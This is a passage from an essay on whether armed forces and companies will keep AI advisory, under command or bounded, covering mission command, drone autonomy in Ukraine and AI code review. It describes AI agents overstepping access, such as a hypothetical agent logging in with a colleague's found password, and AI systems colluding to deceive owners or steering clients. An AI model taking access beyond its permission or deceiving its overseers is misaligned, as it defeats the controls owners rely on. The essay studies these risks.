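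Sotala's best reply was that a company could treat the AI like a junior employee. Managers would supervise it closely and give it narrow responsibilities at first, then expand them as it learned from its mistakes and they came to trust it. He asked whether shareholders and insurers would necessarily call that irresponsible. They probably wouldn't, because managers would base each expansion on how the AI had handled its earlier responsibilities, and no board would ever have to vote on whether an AI should run the company.

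How far people can hand decisions over to AI depends on how quickly it builds up a record. Suppose a manager's approval of a purchase order costs $20 in working time, and a disastrous order costs the company $1 million. Even if the manager would catch every disaster, approval is worth paying for only if more than one order in 50,000 would be disastrous. If a system has handled n similar orders without a disaster, the company can be about 95% confident that the true rate of disasters is below 3/n. It therefore needs about 150,000 orders without a disaster to show that it can stop checking. A large retailer might reach that number within months, but a company that makes two acquisitions a year will never build so long a record, and neither will a general staff, which may fight one major war in a generation.

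The junior-employee argument is therefore strong for frequent, similar decisions and weak for the rare ones that the founder had in mind. In its defence, boards choose chief executives by promoting people who did well in smaller jobs and trusting that their good judgment will carry over, without requiring 150,000 clean decisions first. But they have more reason to trust people in this way than an AI. People's weaknesses are familiar, and they have careers and reputations to lose. An AI's mistakes may be of an unfamiliar kind, and its developer may replace it with a new version that has no record.

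His last reply was that privately held companies don't have to satisfy external shareholders. This removes a source of blame, but an owner can still lose a fortune if a machine acts recklessly, and lenders and insurers can object. Private ownership mostly matters because owners vary more than boards do. If a few bold owners succeed with autonomous systems, they make the practice normal enough for cautious boards to follow. Similarly, a dictator has no shareholders and may have no courts to fear, but he can still lose a war.

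### AI as a normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give a more thorough account of why people would stay in charge. Narayanan told Yascha Mounk in an interview that he expects a transformation perhaps on the scale of electricity, so "normal" doesn't mean mundane. Electricity took decades to raise productivity because factory owners first had to redesign their buildings and reorganise their workers. He and Kapoor expect AI to take decades too, with people and organisations keeping control throughout.

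They argue that adoption is slowest where mistakes are most serious. They had earlier listed about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting crime or child maltreatment. Most used simple statistical methods that were decades old. One reason is that complex models fail in ways that tests miss. The health software company Epic sold hospitals a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool had looked accurate in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases. Its predictions were based partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it had partly been detecting sepsis that doctors had already found.

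This is good evidence that institutions are slow to trust models they don't understand, but weaker evidence that they keep people in charge, because they can use a simple formula to decide cases without a person just as well as a complicated one. The people these systems misjudge bear much of the harm, so the founder would have expected institutions to automate here.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect market forces to be the main reason people stay in control of AI, since "poorly controlled AI will be too error prone to make business sense." They predict that more and more jobs will consist of specifying what AI should do and overseeing it, just as factory workers moved to monitoring assembly lines and dealing with breakdowns when machines took over manual labour. They think companies will always be tempted to remove these steps and let AI do the whole task, but that the resulting accidents will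 discourage this.

But Narayanan and Kapoor don't conclude that AI should only advise. They argue that if a person has to approve every action, most of the benefit of automation disappears, and the person either approves actions without scrutiny or loses to a less safe competitor. They prefer controls that let a system act within limits, such as audits, access only to what it needs, reversible actions, and circuit breakers that stop it when it crosses a safety threshold. A forum post, *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, interprets Narayanan as expecting AI to make most of a chief executive's decisions. He and Kapoor therefore support the founder's premise that losses make organisations careful, but not the prediction that careful organisations will keep AI as an adviser.

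Self-driving cars are the argument's own example of a market that rewards caution. Waymo was careful and did best. Cruise was more aggressive and fell behind after it lost its licence. Uber, whose safety culture was notoriously lax, had to sell its self-driving unit, so poor safety did hurt it, contrary to what the founder expected. But Waymo succeeded by carrying passengers with nobody at the wheel. Although it had the most to lose from a crash, it worked for years to make full automation reliable rather than settle for advising human drivers.

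Narayanan and Kapoor leave military AI out of their essay, so it gives no direct support to the claim about generals. They also think that superintelligence, as people usually describe it, is an incoherent idea, because people who use AI become more capable along with it. They expect AI to be far ahead of people mainly where speed matters, as in chess, and predict that it won't do meaningfully better than trained teams of people at forecasting events such as elections. If they are right, a general would gain little by handing strategy to AI, because strategy depends heavily on such forecasts. But people who expect superintelligent AI reject their prediction about forecasting.

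### What they have said in 2026

Narayanan and Kapoor have kept their framework as AI agents have improved. In June, their *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t* (2026) described knowledge work as a sandwich of deciding, executing and delivering. They argue that AI shrinks the executing layer, but that better capabilities alone won't automate the other two. In May, Google claimed that its agents had built an operating system from a single prompt, for $916.92. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) noted in their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, that the prompt was many thousands of lines long. This partly supports their argument, because somebody had to work out what to ask for, although Google did not report how much of that was human effort. They also accept that agents can increasingly work on some tasks for very long periods with little or no help.

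In July, Narayanan drew a sharper line between the work AI will do and the work people will keep, in a part of the Mounk interview that Kling (2026) quotes in *AI Links, 7/18/2026*. He expects AI to do any task that people can specify precisely, and people to keep the rest, including working out what to do next, because of "unknown unknowns". This is close to the founder's distinction between burgers and strategy. But it also implies that a company will hand over more of its work as it learns to specify more of it. Narayanan now takes seriously the possibility that AI could automate most cognitive labour, according to the abstract of his seminar in Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Adapting to the Transformation of Knowledge Work* (2026).

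He and Kapoor still stress that agents are less reliable than their average scores suggest. The Berkman Klein Center (2026) describes a paper in which they and colleagues propose measuring reliability separately from accuracy, because reliability has lagged behind. The difference matters a lot to a buyer who answers for losses, because an agent that succeeds on 95% of contracts is hard to use if nobody can tell in advance which 5% it will ruin. But this is a reason to wait for a more reliable agent, and developers are working on one.

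Kapoor and Narayanan have also stated two limits to their argument. The first, which they wrote about in May, is that an attacker can do harm without going through the slow process of organisational adoption. They had misuse by criminals and hostile states in mind, but an intelligence agency's hacking unit may be more like such an attacker than like a hospital buying software. Narayanan gave the second in his keynote *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), where he said the framework is correct unless there is a discontinuity, such as one from recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI. He also explained why he isn't very worried about that possibility. The reports of faster AI development at Anthropic make it less remote than it was in 2025, but doubling the speed of development is not a discontinuity. An August essay listed in Narayanan and Kapoor's *At a glance* argues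 from two case studies that AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research.

Critics think that these limits matter more than the framework allows. *AI is not normal technology* accepts that AI's effects may be gradual at first, but denies that this makes AI continuous with earlier technologies. A company may keep people in charge of its decisions for ten years and then stop. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes both that adoption will be slow and that control is enough without alignment, which means making a system's goals match those of the people it serves. If audits and circuit breakers can't restrain a capable system whose goals differ from the organisation's, an organisation that wants control and pays for it could still fail to get it.

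### Advisory AI for safety's sake

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, and his colleagues propose a similar design in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). Their "Scientist AI" would explain and predict without having goals of its own. One part would form theories about the world from data, and another would use them to answer questions, giving probabilities that reflect its uncertainty. Researchers could use it to speed up science or to check other AI. For example, it could estimate the chance that an agent's proposed action would cause harm and block the action if that chance was too high.

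Bengio recommends building Scientist AI because a superintelligent agent might escape human control, which would be bad for everyone, not only its owner. The founder was instead predicting what people would buy. If accountable buyers prefer an adviser anyway, they would already want the kind of AI Bengio recommends. But an owner could ask a Scientist AI which action would best achieve some aim and have simple code carry out the answer, much as trading firms do with price predictions. And if Gwern Branwen is right that agents also think better, Scientist AI would be the weaker adviser, so people may choose it only if rules require it or they strongly fear agents.

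### Whether the person still improves the decision

The founder's argument seems to rest on who bears the losses, but that alone can't justify keeping AI advisory. A director who bears the loss from every mistake wants as few expensive mistakes as possible, so she should keep the decision only if her judgment improves the outcome.

Suppose an AI proposes 100 plans, of which ten are bad and would each lose $10 million. The director catches 60% of the bad plans but also wrongly rejects 5% of the good ones, each of which would have earned $2 million. Her review saves $60 million and costs $9 million in lost earnings. If a better AI proposes only one bad plan in 100 and her judgment stays the same, her review saves $6 million on average and costs about $10 million. She still answers for losses, which now gives her a reason to let the AI act without her review.

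The advisory view therefore depends most on people still being able to recognise the machine's serious mistakes. It may hold longest in war. If the one bad plan would lose $1 billion, the same review saves $600 million on average and is worth keeping, even with the better AI. But the mistakes that remain in a very capable system's plans are likely to be the ones people find hardest to see. If the director catches only 1% of bad plans, her review saves only the $10 million it costs, even when a bad plan would lose $1 billion. A general who can't follow a superintelligent system's plan may be in that position, and his approval then gives him little protection from its errors or its disobedience.

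## The view that they will want agents that act but stay under command

A general might still be able to command a machine whose plans he can't follow, because he already commands officers without approving most of their plans. He gives them a task and some limits, and replaces them if they fail. Some people expect armed forces and companies to want the same arrangement with AI, and to buy systems that show initiative in carrying out an order but don't choose their own aims, and that stop when someone in authority tells them to.

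### How officers and managers delegate

Armies call this way of delegating "mission command". It grew out of the nineteenth-century Prussian army, whose commanders couldn't reach distant units fast enough to direct them. The commander states the aim, the reason for it and the limits, and subordinates choose the means. Suppose a battalion commander tells a company to hold a bridge until noon so that the rest of the brigade can cross the river, and not to shell the village beside it. The company arrives and finds the bridge destroyed. A captain who knows only the order has nothing left to hold. If he also knows the reason, he can look for a ford and guard that instead without asking anyone, though he still can't shell the village.

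Companies similarly use budgets, permissions and reporting duties to control managers who act on their own. A regional manager may have $2 million to spend this year, permission to hire staff and sign leases of up to five years, and a duty to report every month. Head office is in the loop for a ten-year lease, on the loop when it reads her reports, and out of the loop for nearly everything else. It can still cut her budget or dismiss her.

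Mission command would suit a buyer who wants speed, because it lets a machine respond to a surprise at once, as long as the response serves the aim and respects the limits. This avoids the delay over novel actions that Omohundro described. Narayanan and Kapoor's preference for letting AI act within limits is close to mission command.

Mission command works between people partly because they know one another. A commander who has trained with a captain for years can guess how the captain will interpret an order, and the captain knows he may face a court martial for ignoring it. A new AI system has no such history with its commander and no career to lose. A careful buyer would therefore rely more on limits that hold whatever the system is trying to do, such as which networks it can reach, how much it can spend and who can switch it off.

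### Many bounded services instead of one agent

*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) explains how AI far beyond human ability could work within such limits. It describes a growing collection of services rather than a single mind. One system translates, another designs spacecraft, and others develop new services when somebody wants them. Together they could do whatever a general-purpose agent could, but no single system would need every ability or an aim beyond its current task. Each would deliver "bounded results with bounded resources in bounded times".

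Drexler uses translation as an example of a narrow job that needs broad knowledge. A perfect translator would have to understand chemistry, sport, history and human motives, but it would still only turn one text into another. He expects developers to narrow such systems further as they improve them, because work outside the task wastes computing time. He writes that the parts of a well-optimised system for developing AI would have "no spare time to daydream about world domination".

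Gwern Branwen challenges this view by arguing that agents think better because they choose their own data and experiments. Drexler's model deals with this by separating learning from use. A laboratory's development system can look for better data and run experiments, then produce a finished translator that does neither. Developers can also collect experience from every system in use and send out upgrades, as makers of self-driving cars can. An army could do this too, but not for drones whose radio links the enemy has jammed. Those drones would have to learn in the field or fall behind an enemy who changes tactics.

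Drexler also draws on the philosopher Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal. People mostly cite the thesis as a warning that a brilliant machine could have a terrible goal, but Drexler observes that such a machine could equally have a limited one. A system that has to design a pump by Friday with $5,000 of computing time has much less reason to protect itself and gather resources than one whose goal is to get as much of something as possible, forever.

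Drexler argues that buyers value what a system does, such as driving a car or disarming an opponent, and that neither military nor economic rivalry in itself requires an agent with open-ended goals. If he is right, competition should push armed forces and companies towards better services rather than more autonomous AI.

But some buyers have open-ended goals. The owner of an investment fund may want more money, and might pay more for a machine that keeps finding ways to earn it than for any list of services. Drexler warns that autonomous corporations that maximised profit without constraint could create enormous risks. Most boards also have an open-ended aim, and pursue it by assigning bounded tasks and deciding each year what comes next. In Drexler's model, such a company stays under human command as long as people keep making those decisions.

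### Who chooses the strategy

Drexler thinks armed forces and companies will want AI agents that act but stay under command. He accepts that AI will take over tactical decisions such as guiding missiles and trading at high speed, where the slower side loses. In strategy, the stakes are higher and speed matters less. A system that can make excellent decisions can also suggest excellent options, so leaders can use its judgment and still make the choice themselves.

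This is also a reply to the worry that an enemy's AI could revise its campaign plan every ten minutes. Leaders can approve a strategy in advance that includes very fast responses. US nuclear planners, for example, have revised their strategy over decades, but it provides for a massive counterstrike at short notice. Drexler adds that a leader under time pressure could choose quickly, by instinct, from a menu of good options. He thinks surprises that demand a large, immediate and unplanned change of strategy will be rare.

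Such cases may well be rare, but rare events can decide wars, and a leader who has two minutes to choose from a list of options has little control over what is on the list. The nuclear example shows this weakness as well as the strength Drexler sees in it, because a president who has to decide before missiles land depends almost completely on the people who wrote the plan.

Drexler's argument is a better answer to the problem of a director who can no longer spot a machine's mistakes. He wants the AI to offer several options, none of which is worse than another in every respect. One plan might cost more money, and another might risk more lives. A director who can't find the errors in either can still say which drawback she would rather accept. Her choice gives the machine information about what she wants, which it needs however competent it becomes. But this doesn't protect her if the stated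 expense or risk is wrong.

The machine might also learn to steer her. If its developer trains it to get good results, it can improve its score by pushing clients towards the plan it prefers. Drexler proposes training it to predict what would follow from each option, without rewarding it for what the client chooses. He concedes that competition may still favour systems with more appealing messages, since consultants tend to sell more advice when their clients like it.

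He expects senior leaders to keep their authority "unless forcibly dislodged", possibly by more powerful people who no longer trust them. He argues that unless leaders are very confident that AI will choose as they would, the risks grow and the benefits shrink as they hand over higher-level decisions. This is plausible for presidents and chief executives, who have spent their careers acquiring the right to decide. It is less plausible for the staff below them, who may be glad to pass on a difficult decision and the blame for it.

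### Oracle, genie or sovereign

*Superintelligence 15*, a guide for a group reading Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, summarises his types of advanced AI, which make the buyer's options clearer. An oracle only answers questions. A genie carries out a high-level command and then waits for the next one. A sovereign acts on its own in the world, possibly to pursue long-range objectives. Bostrom also suggests that a genie or a sovereign could have a preview function that describes what the system is about to do.

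The names make the differences sound larger than they are. By this definition, an AI that did an ordinary office job without waiting for instructions would be a sovereign. A genie given a broad command can also act much like a sovereign. If a minister tells it to photograph an airfield, it finishes in an hour and waits for the next command, but if the minister tells it to win the war, it may not come back for another command for years.

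A ministry or a board would probably order a genie with a preview for most work. Unlike an oracle, it does the job itself, and it gives its owner a natural point to change course. For standing tasks such as air defence or fraud detection, waiting for a command defeats the purpose, so they would want something like a very small sovereign, with one objective, a short list of permitted actions and an off switch. Mission command covers both, because an order can set a single job or a continuing duty.

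It is hard to see why armed forces or companies would order a sovereign with broad aims. Bostrom thinks the safety ranking of oracles, genies and sovereigns is less obvious than it seems, partly because an oracle or a genie depends on its operator, who may be foolish or cruel. A sovereign that followed its own good aims would offer some protection against such an operator. But a minister who wants command would see that independence as a defect, because the system might also disobey him when he was right.

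Bostrom worries that genies may be a poor compromise. A genie needs enough access to the world to carry out commands, so its owner can't isolate it as he could an oracle. An owner worried enough to lock a genie away might do better to ask it for blueprints and have people build the result. Buyers with competitors will be reluctant to do this, because people would take longer to build it than the genie would.

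### Machines that don't refuse

Another reason for leaders to want agents is that people sometimes disobey. In August 1991, the leaders of a coup in Moscow wanted the KGB's Alpha unit to storm the Russian parliament building. Its officers refused, and the coup collapsed within days. Two years earlier, Major General Xu Qinxian had refused to lead his army against protesters in Beijing, and other officers led it in without him. Companies have the same problem on a smaller scale when employees strike or leak documents. In 2018, thousands of Google's staff objected to its work on a Pentagon project to analyse drone footage, and Google let the contract lapse.

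A leader who needs many people's cooperation is strongly constrained. Suppose an unlawful order needs 20 officers, each 90% likely to comply. If they decide independently, the chance that all 20 comply is only 12%. If machines do the work of 17 of them, the order needs three people, and the chance rises to 73%. Real officers are more likely to obey once others have, so 12% is probably too low. But a leader still gains a lot if he can remove most of the people who might refuse.

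In 2025, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argued that AI could make coups easier by replacing the many people who have had to help, or at least stand aside, for someone to seize power. They worry about leaders who make AI systems loyal to themselves, about systems with loyalties that others can't detect, and about a small group having sole access to the most capable AI. They want rules that forbid AI systems to help anyone stage a coup.

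A ruler with this motive wants machines that act without approval from lawyers, officers or engineers but obey him at once. They wouldn't be fully autonomous, because he could stop them, but nobody else could use them to stop him. Drexler's limits don't prevent this, because a plotter can use a reliable service with a bounded task as well as anyone else can. Drexler acknowledges that his model makes the question of what AI might choose to do easier to tackle, and draws attention to what people might choose to do with it.

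Hill and Gerras (2024), who teach at the US Army War College, apply a similar argument to authoritarian states. They write that totalitarian regimes face a threat from their own armed forces, and that autonomous systems would reduce their dependence on soldiers while tightening central control. They also point to shrinking working-age populations in Russia and China, so machines could make up for a shortage of recruits as well as replace soldiers who might rebel. The motive is plausible, but Hill and Gerras offer no case of a regime that bought a weapon for this reason, and they urge the United States to lead in the same technology.

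The motive could matter most in armies that can't use mission command with people. A ruler who fears a coup often forbids his officers to take the initiative, because an officer who can move his tanks without asking could also use them against the ruler. This makes his army fight worse. An obedient machine would let him have initiative at the front without that danger. A democracy that already trusts its captains would gain less. But the US demand that AI vendors set no limits of their own on military use suggests that elected leaders can want obedience too.

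### Why a ruler might not trust them

A suspicious ruler has good reasons to distrust software. He can tap his generals' telephones, move them to new posts before they make friends, and set up a second army to guard against the first. He can't use these methods on a neural network, and he probably can't read it either. Its builder may have secretly designed it to serve someone else, and a foreign builder may be beyond his reach.

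This problem is worse when the robots all run the same model, because a single alteration may turn a thousand of them against the ruler. To turn a thousand human guards, a plotter has to approach many of them, and any one of them can report him. A ruler who replaced his guards with robots would therefore give a few engineers far more power over him than any one guard had.

A ruler who uses AI to take or hold power against the wishes of most officials has to trust it, because he can't ask those officials to supervise it. He would also have dismissed the people who could have noticed it misbehaving. If the AI has aims of its own, he may put it in a better position to seize power than any other customer would.

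A ruler could try to manage machines as he manages generals, by buying from rival makers and having each system watch the others. Drexler gives some support for this when he asks, in a different context, whether several very capable systems would collude to deceive their owners. He thinks collusion is fragile when there are many systems with different histories and objectives, when a single defector can expose the plot, and when each decision stands alone and few are visible to the other systems. The ruler could arrange much of this, but he would need several competent AI developers who were loyal to him, or at least unwilling to conspire with one another, and few countries have even one that can compete with the best.

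Autocrats who can build their own systems and inspect them well enough may want obedient agents very much, while the rest may prefer human soldiers whose weaknesses they know. Both groups would use machines at the front before letting them into the palace guard, because a faulty guard can kill the ruler, which is worse for him than losing a battle to a faulty drone.

### Where the limits give way

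Even a buyer who wants to keep an AI agent under command may loosen the limits that make this possible. Suppose a company lets an agent place orders of up to $50,000. Of its 1,000 orders a month, 40 are larger and wait for a manager, and each wait costs $500 in late deliveries, or $20,000 a month in total. Raising the limit to $200,000 would leave only five orders waiting and save $17,500 a month. After a year without trouble, a finance director will find it hard to oppose the change. But the agent acted alone only on orders of up to $50,000 that year, so its record is weak evidence of how it would handle larger ones.

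The cost of supervision depends heavily on how often it happens. *Superintelligence 15* points out that a daily check might cost very little even if the machine did an enormous number of tasks in between, whereas a person who had to understand every internal decision would slow it drastically. The guide adds that supervision could be cheap compared with the catastrophe it prevents and still be too expensive to survive competition, especially if the catastrophe is unlikely. Dropping supervision would save a company money every month, while the disaster might never happen.

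Drexler replies that human guidance is part of delivering a product, since customers have to say what they want first, and AI can help them say it. People can also guide and monitor the fastest part of the work without approving each step. This is a good argument that people will keep setting the goals, but a weaker one that they will limit an agent's authority. A higher spending limit, for example, makes an agent more useful without taking it off its task.

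A limit written in advance will also miss cases that its author didn't foresee. An officer might forbid drones to attack within 300 metres of a hospital. If shells then damage the hospital, the doctors may move their patients to a school. A human pilot who hears about this would understand that the rule now protects the school, but a machine that follows the wording would not. This is why Bostrom would like a genie to look for what its owner intends and not merely obey his words.

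Drexler suggests that developers could train AI to predict what people would approve of, using news, history, fiction and law, which record what people did and what others thought of it. A system could use those predictions to fill gaps in its orders, and ask a person when it was unsure. He points out that machines learned to translate without anyone writing a formal definition of good translation. But translators broadly agree on what makes a translation good. An officer, a lawyer and a villager may disagree about an air strike, so somebody has to decide whose approval the system should predict.

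A preview of the future may not reveal the error. The future is too complicated to show in full, so the machine has to summarise it, and it can mention a troubling detail only if it predicts that the detail might trouble its owner. If it has misunderstood him without detecting the mistake, the summary will probably leave out whatever he would have objected to.

An agent can also stick to its task and still take access nobody gave it. Suppose a manager wants an analysis by Friday, and the agent isn't allowed to use one of the databases it needs. It finds a colleague's password in a shared file and logs in. The task had a deadline and a clear result, and the agent kept nothing for itself, but it broke the limit on its access. Agents exceeded their limits in 2026, most seriously when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

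Drexler argues that gathering power would make a bounded service worse by distracting it from its work. This is convincing for a translator, but less so for the agent with the password, because breaking in was the quickest way to do its work. Armed forces and intelligence agencies will give many agents tasks like this, where success means getting past somebody's defences.

Drexler's better answer is to enforce the limits from outside. Developers can restrict what information a system receives, how much computing it can use and what it remembers from one task to the next, and they can have other systems criticise its proposals. These measures don't require the agent to want to stay within bounds, but the barriers must hold against a system that may be better at finding weaknesses than the people who built the barriers. Drexler expects defenders to have superhuman help too, and to be able to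 give it far more resources than any single agent has. That seems right for a government that prepares early, but optimistic for a company that installs the agent before thinking about security.

Bounded services can also combine into an unbounded system. Drexler's services include one that coordinates all the others. If an executive leaves the coordination to that service and tells it to keep the company growing, it can issue bounded tasks indefinitely, and nobody has to approve the series. Drexler accepts that no clear line separates safe services from unsafe agents, and he thinks somebody will probably build such agents unless others actively prevent it.

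## What it costs to keep a person in the decision

A manager slows down an AI coordinator by approving every task it issues. Whether competition forces her to stop depends on how much the delay hurts her organization, which varies greatly between tasks.

### Seconds to stop a missile

Suppose a ship's radar picks up a missile 25 km away, roughly where a missile skimming the waves comes over the horizon. At 300 metres a second it arrives in about 83 seconds, and at 1,000 metres a second in 25. An officer who needs 10 seconds to look at a target and approve a shot can deal with either missile if it comes alone. If twenty come together and he reviews them one after another, he needs 200 seconds, and the first missiles hit the ship before he has looked at half of the twenty.

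He has less time than that, because the ship's own missile needs time to reach the attacker. If it travels at 1,000 metres a second and must meet the attacker at least 5 km from the ship, he has about 62 seconds to decide on a slower missile and 15 on a faster one. Four officers could share twenty slow missiles, but twenty fast ones would need an officer each. If a radar aircraft saw the missiles at 100 km, one officer could review all twenty slow missiles, and three could review the fast ones. An armed force can therefore make some time for human approval with better sensors and more staff, though not against every attack.

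Real missile defences mostly solve the problem by having people make the decision before the attack. On warships with Aegis, the US Navy's air-defence system, the captain can set rules for which objects the computer treats as threats, based on things like speed, height and direction, and for whether it waits for a person before firing. He can require approval for every shot in quiet waters and switch to automatic fire when he expects an attack. Patriot, the US Army's ground-based system, has a semi-automatic mode in which an operator approves each shot and an automatic mode in which the operator can only stop it. Crews also mark out corridors for friendly aircraft. Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025), in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, point out that some loitering munitions, which circle until they find a target,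 can also switch between human-authorised and AI-run modes depending on the mission.

With these settings, people approve a rule instead of each target. They can spend an hour deciding on the rule, which the weapon then applies at machine speed. This is safest when little besides an incoming missile matches the rule, and even then crews make terrible mistakes, as in the Patriot and Vincennes shootdowns. It is less safe when the machine must recognise targets by appearance. Simmons-Edler and colleagues warn that a weapon tested only in temperate Europe may do worse in the tropics, even if its training covered both, and that such failures can be hard to detect.

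So requiring approval for each shot can lose a ship, but navies can avoid that cost while keeping the rules and the off switch.

### Drones that lose their pilots

In Ukraine, the main problem with keeping a person involved is the radio link. The pilot of a small attack drone steers by watching its video, and Russian jammers near the target cut the link just before the drone hits. According to a Ukrainian deputy minister cited by Janes, a defence publisher, the pilot therefore typically picks the target when the drone is 500 to 1,000 metres away, about the range at which Russian tactical jammers tend to work. The drone's camera and a small computer then keep the target in view and steer towards it without the pilot's help. At 25 metres a second, this last stretch takes 20 to 40 seconds.

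The best-known figures come from CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, which puts drones' success rate at around 10 to 20% without autonomous navigation and around 70 to 80% with it. It also says that a strike with autonomous navigation often takes one or two drones instead of eight or nine. The two claims are consistent, since a strike takes about eight drones on average at a 12% success rate and 1.3 at 75%.

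The report draws on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian officials and with Ukrainian and American manufacturers, some of whom sell such systems, rather than on a trial in which the same crews flew both kinds of drone against the same jamming. It also describes the improvement as three to four times, while the midpoints of its own ranges imply five. The improvement is very likely real, but its exact size is uncertain.

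A 2026 test offers some support. According to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ministry of Defence and Brave1 conduct large-scale testing of drones*, seven companies each had up to three attempts to hit a moving, lightly armoured vehicle. The drone had to fly 2 km, lock on from at least 500 metres away and finish the attack with the pilot's hands off the controls. Six companies passed by hitting the target at least twice. A drone with a 75% hit rate would have an 84% chance of passing, compared with 6% for a drone with a 15% hit rate, so the results fit the higher CSIS range much better. But the ministry does not mention jamming or enemy fire, and it did not test pilots steering by hand for comparison.

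The ministry also claims that successful strikes with AI guidance have increased tenfold since the beginning of the year, although it gives no starting number. It says a person still decides whether to strike. Euromaidan Press' *One click from operator* (2026) describes an interceptor that also leaves this decision to a person, and that shot down a Russian attack drone in June. The operator chooses the target with one click, and the interceptor flies to it, using AI to recognise and follow it. Some Russian attack drones now fly at up to 600 km/h, and at that speed they cover 500 metres in three seconds. That is too fast for most people to steer the interceptor by hand in the final approach, but a drone first seen 25 km away takes two and a half minutes to arrive, so the operator has plenty of time to choose the target.

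For most of these weapons, then, having a person choose the target adds little expense, but having one steer by hand adds a great deal. An army that made pilots steer all the way to impact might need five times as many drones to destroy the same targets. It can avoid buying the extra drones and still have a person choose every target, as long as the link holds until the pilot has seen the target.

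The link between a drone and its operator often fails before the drone reaches its target. An expert quoted in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* describes an operator guiding a drone to the right area, where the drone can search for the target itself if it loses contact. He expects armies to need operators for years, partly because a drone that flies 200 km alone may make an error on the way and endanger friendly troops or civilians. Jamming still gives the attacker a reason to take that risk. UNITED24 Media's *Why Ukraine’s Electronic Warfare Defenses Can’t Stop Autonomous Shahed Drones* cites a Ukrainian adviser, Serhii Beskrestnov, who says that two jamming systems over Kyiv block drones that rely on satellite navigation or radio, but that autonomous ones still strike the city.

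Whoever runs the communications link can cut it, just as an enemy can. Kryzhanivska (2026), in *Ukraine Drone Brief*, describes new speed restrictions in November on Starshield, the satellite service that Ukrainian crews use to intercept Russian drones. After three days, all missions that used it had reportedly failed. An army that needs a link for every approval depends on the continued goodwill of the link's operator, which may persuade some generals who aren't worried about jamming to take the person out of the decision.

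When a person can't see the target in time, armed forces can approve an area instead, as they do in missile defence. Amir (2026), in *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it*, describes a Swedish drone that chose and struck a target inside an area people had marked on a map. The map limits where the drone can attack, but nobody approves the particular thing it hits. How much control this gives people depends on what else is in the area, so they have less control over an attack in a town than over one in a few square kilometres of trench, where there are fewer things they didn't anticipate.

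### Too few pilots

Ukraine would have a reason to automate even without jamming, because Russia has far more soldiers. Ukrainian officials and manufacturers repeatedly told CSIS that they want to replace soldiers in direct combat with machines. Autonomy also shortens training. Learning to fly a small drone by hand used to take extensive flight time, while a soldier can learn to use one with autonomous features in between 30 minutes and a day. Kryzhanivska reports that Ukraine allocated around €30 billion in 2026 to buy 9 million drones, so it needs many people who can use them.

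Suppose a pilot spends 20 minutes flying each drone by hand and hits a target with 15% of them. He makes three flights an hour and hits a target about once every two hours. If software does the flying and he spends one minute choosing each target, he can direct 60 drones an hour. At a 75% success rate, he hits 45 targets an hour, a hundred times as many as before, while still choosing every one. An army would need ten people like him to launch 600 drones in an hour, compared with 200 pilots flying by hand.

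The shortage is therefore a strong reason to automate flying, but a much weaker reason to automate the choice of target. The case for automating target choice becomes stronger if armies launch tens of thousands of drones at once, because even one minute of a person's time per drone would then require hundreds of people.

### The queue for review

Companies face a similar problem when AI produces work faster than people can check it. Software firms have the best records of this because developers submit most changes to a program as "pull requests", which colleagues usually review before adding them to the product.

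*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told staff to use AI to double the number of code changes each engineer completed. Monthly changes per active developer rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. The company's total grew 3.1-fold, while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold.

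The company didn't make the extra changes wait for human review. The share of changes that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that an AI reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. The share that a person commented on fell from about 39% to 21%. For every 100 changes the company had before, it now had 310. People commented on about 65 of these, up from 39, so they were doing more careful reviewing than before. But about 99 changes had no human review, up from 11.

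If the company had kept its old standard for human review without giving each reviewer more work, the number of changes it made could have grown only as fast as the number of reviewers, by a factor of 1.5. By this rough estimate, it would have produced about half as many changes in April 2026 as it did. Few competitive firms would accept that unless they expected unreviewed changes to do serious damage.

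He and colleagues found no sign of a sudden drop in quality. For example, developers did not have to undo a larger share of changes. They warn that such measures miss some defects, as well as damage that makes code harder to maintain later. The company also gave its staff unlimited AI tools, so its experience is closer to the best case than to the average. Developers chose when to start using AI, which makes its effect hard to isolate. In a more conservative comparison, the gain for each developer is 1.46 times.

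Open-source projects show some of the same pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined 224 organisations that publish AI code. People reviewed about 80% of changes with no detectable AI involvement and typically a somewhat smaller share of changes with it, though this difference disappeared when the analysis weighted the results by contributor. Among contributors the paper calls "fleet operators", the share of changes that people reviewed fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that when a person and an AI made a change together, project members usually closed it without explicit review. Reviewing AI code can also take longer. One analysis of 278,790 review conversations, cited in *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), found 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-generated code than for code by people, although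 He and colleagues found no such increase at their company.

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) compares more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where people store and share code, before and after they adopted AI tools. Together, the tools raised the number of saved code changes by 180%, but projects by only 50% and finished releases by only 30%. The paper gives no figure for how agents that work unattended affect releases, because those agents can't release software themselves (Eastwood, *AI boosts worker productivity*). Without those agents, saved changes rose by about 140%, still far more than the 30% rise in releases.

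Demirer and colleagues explain the gap with a model in which each stage combines AI output with human effort. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, which means that more of one makes up very poorly for a lack of the other. If code (C) and human effort (H) have equal weight in a single stage, output is

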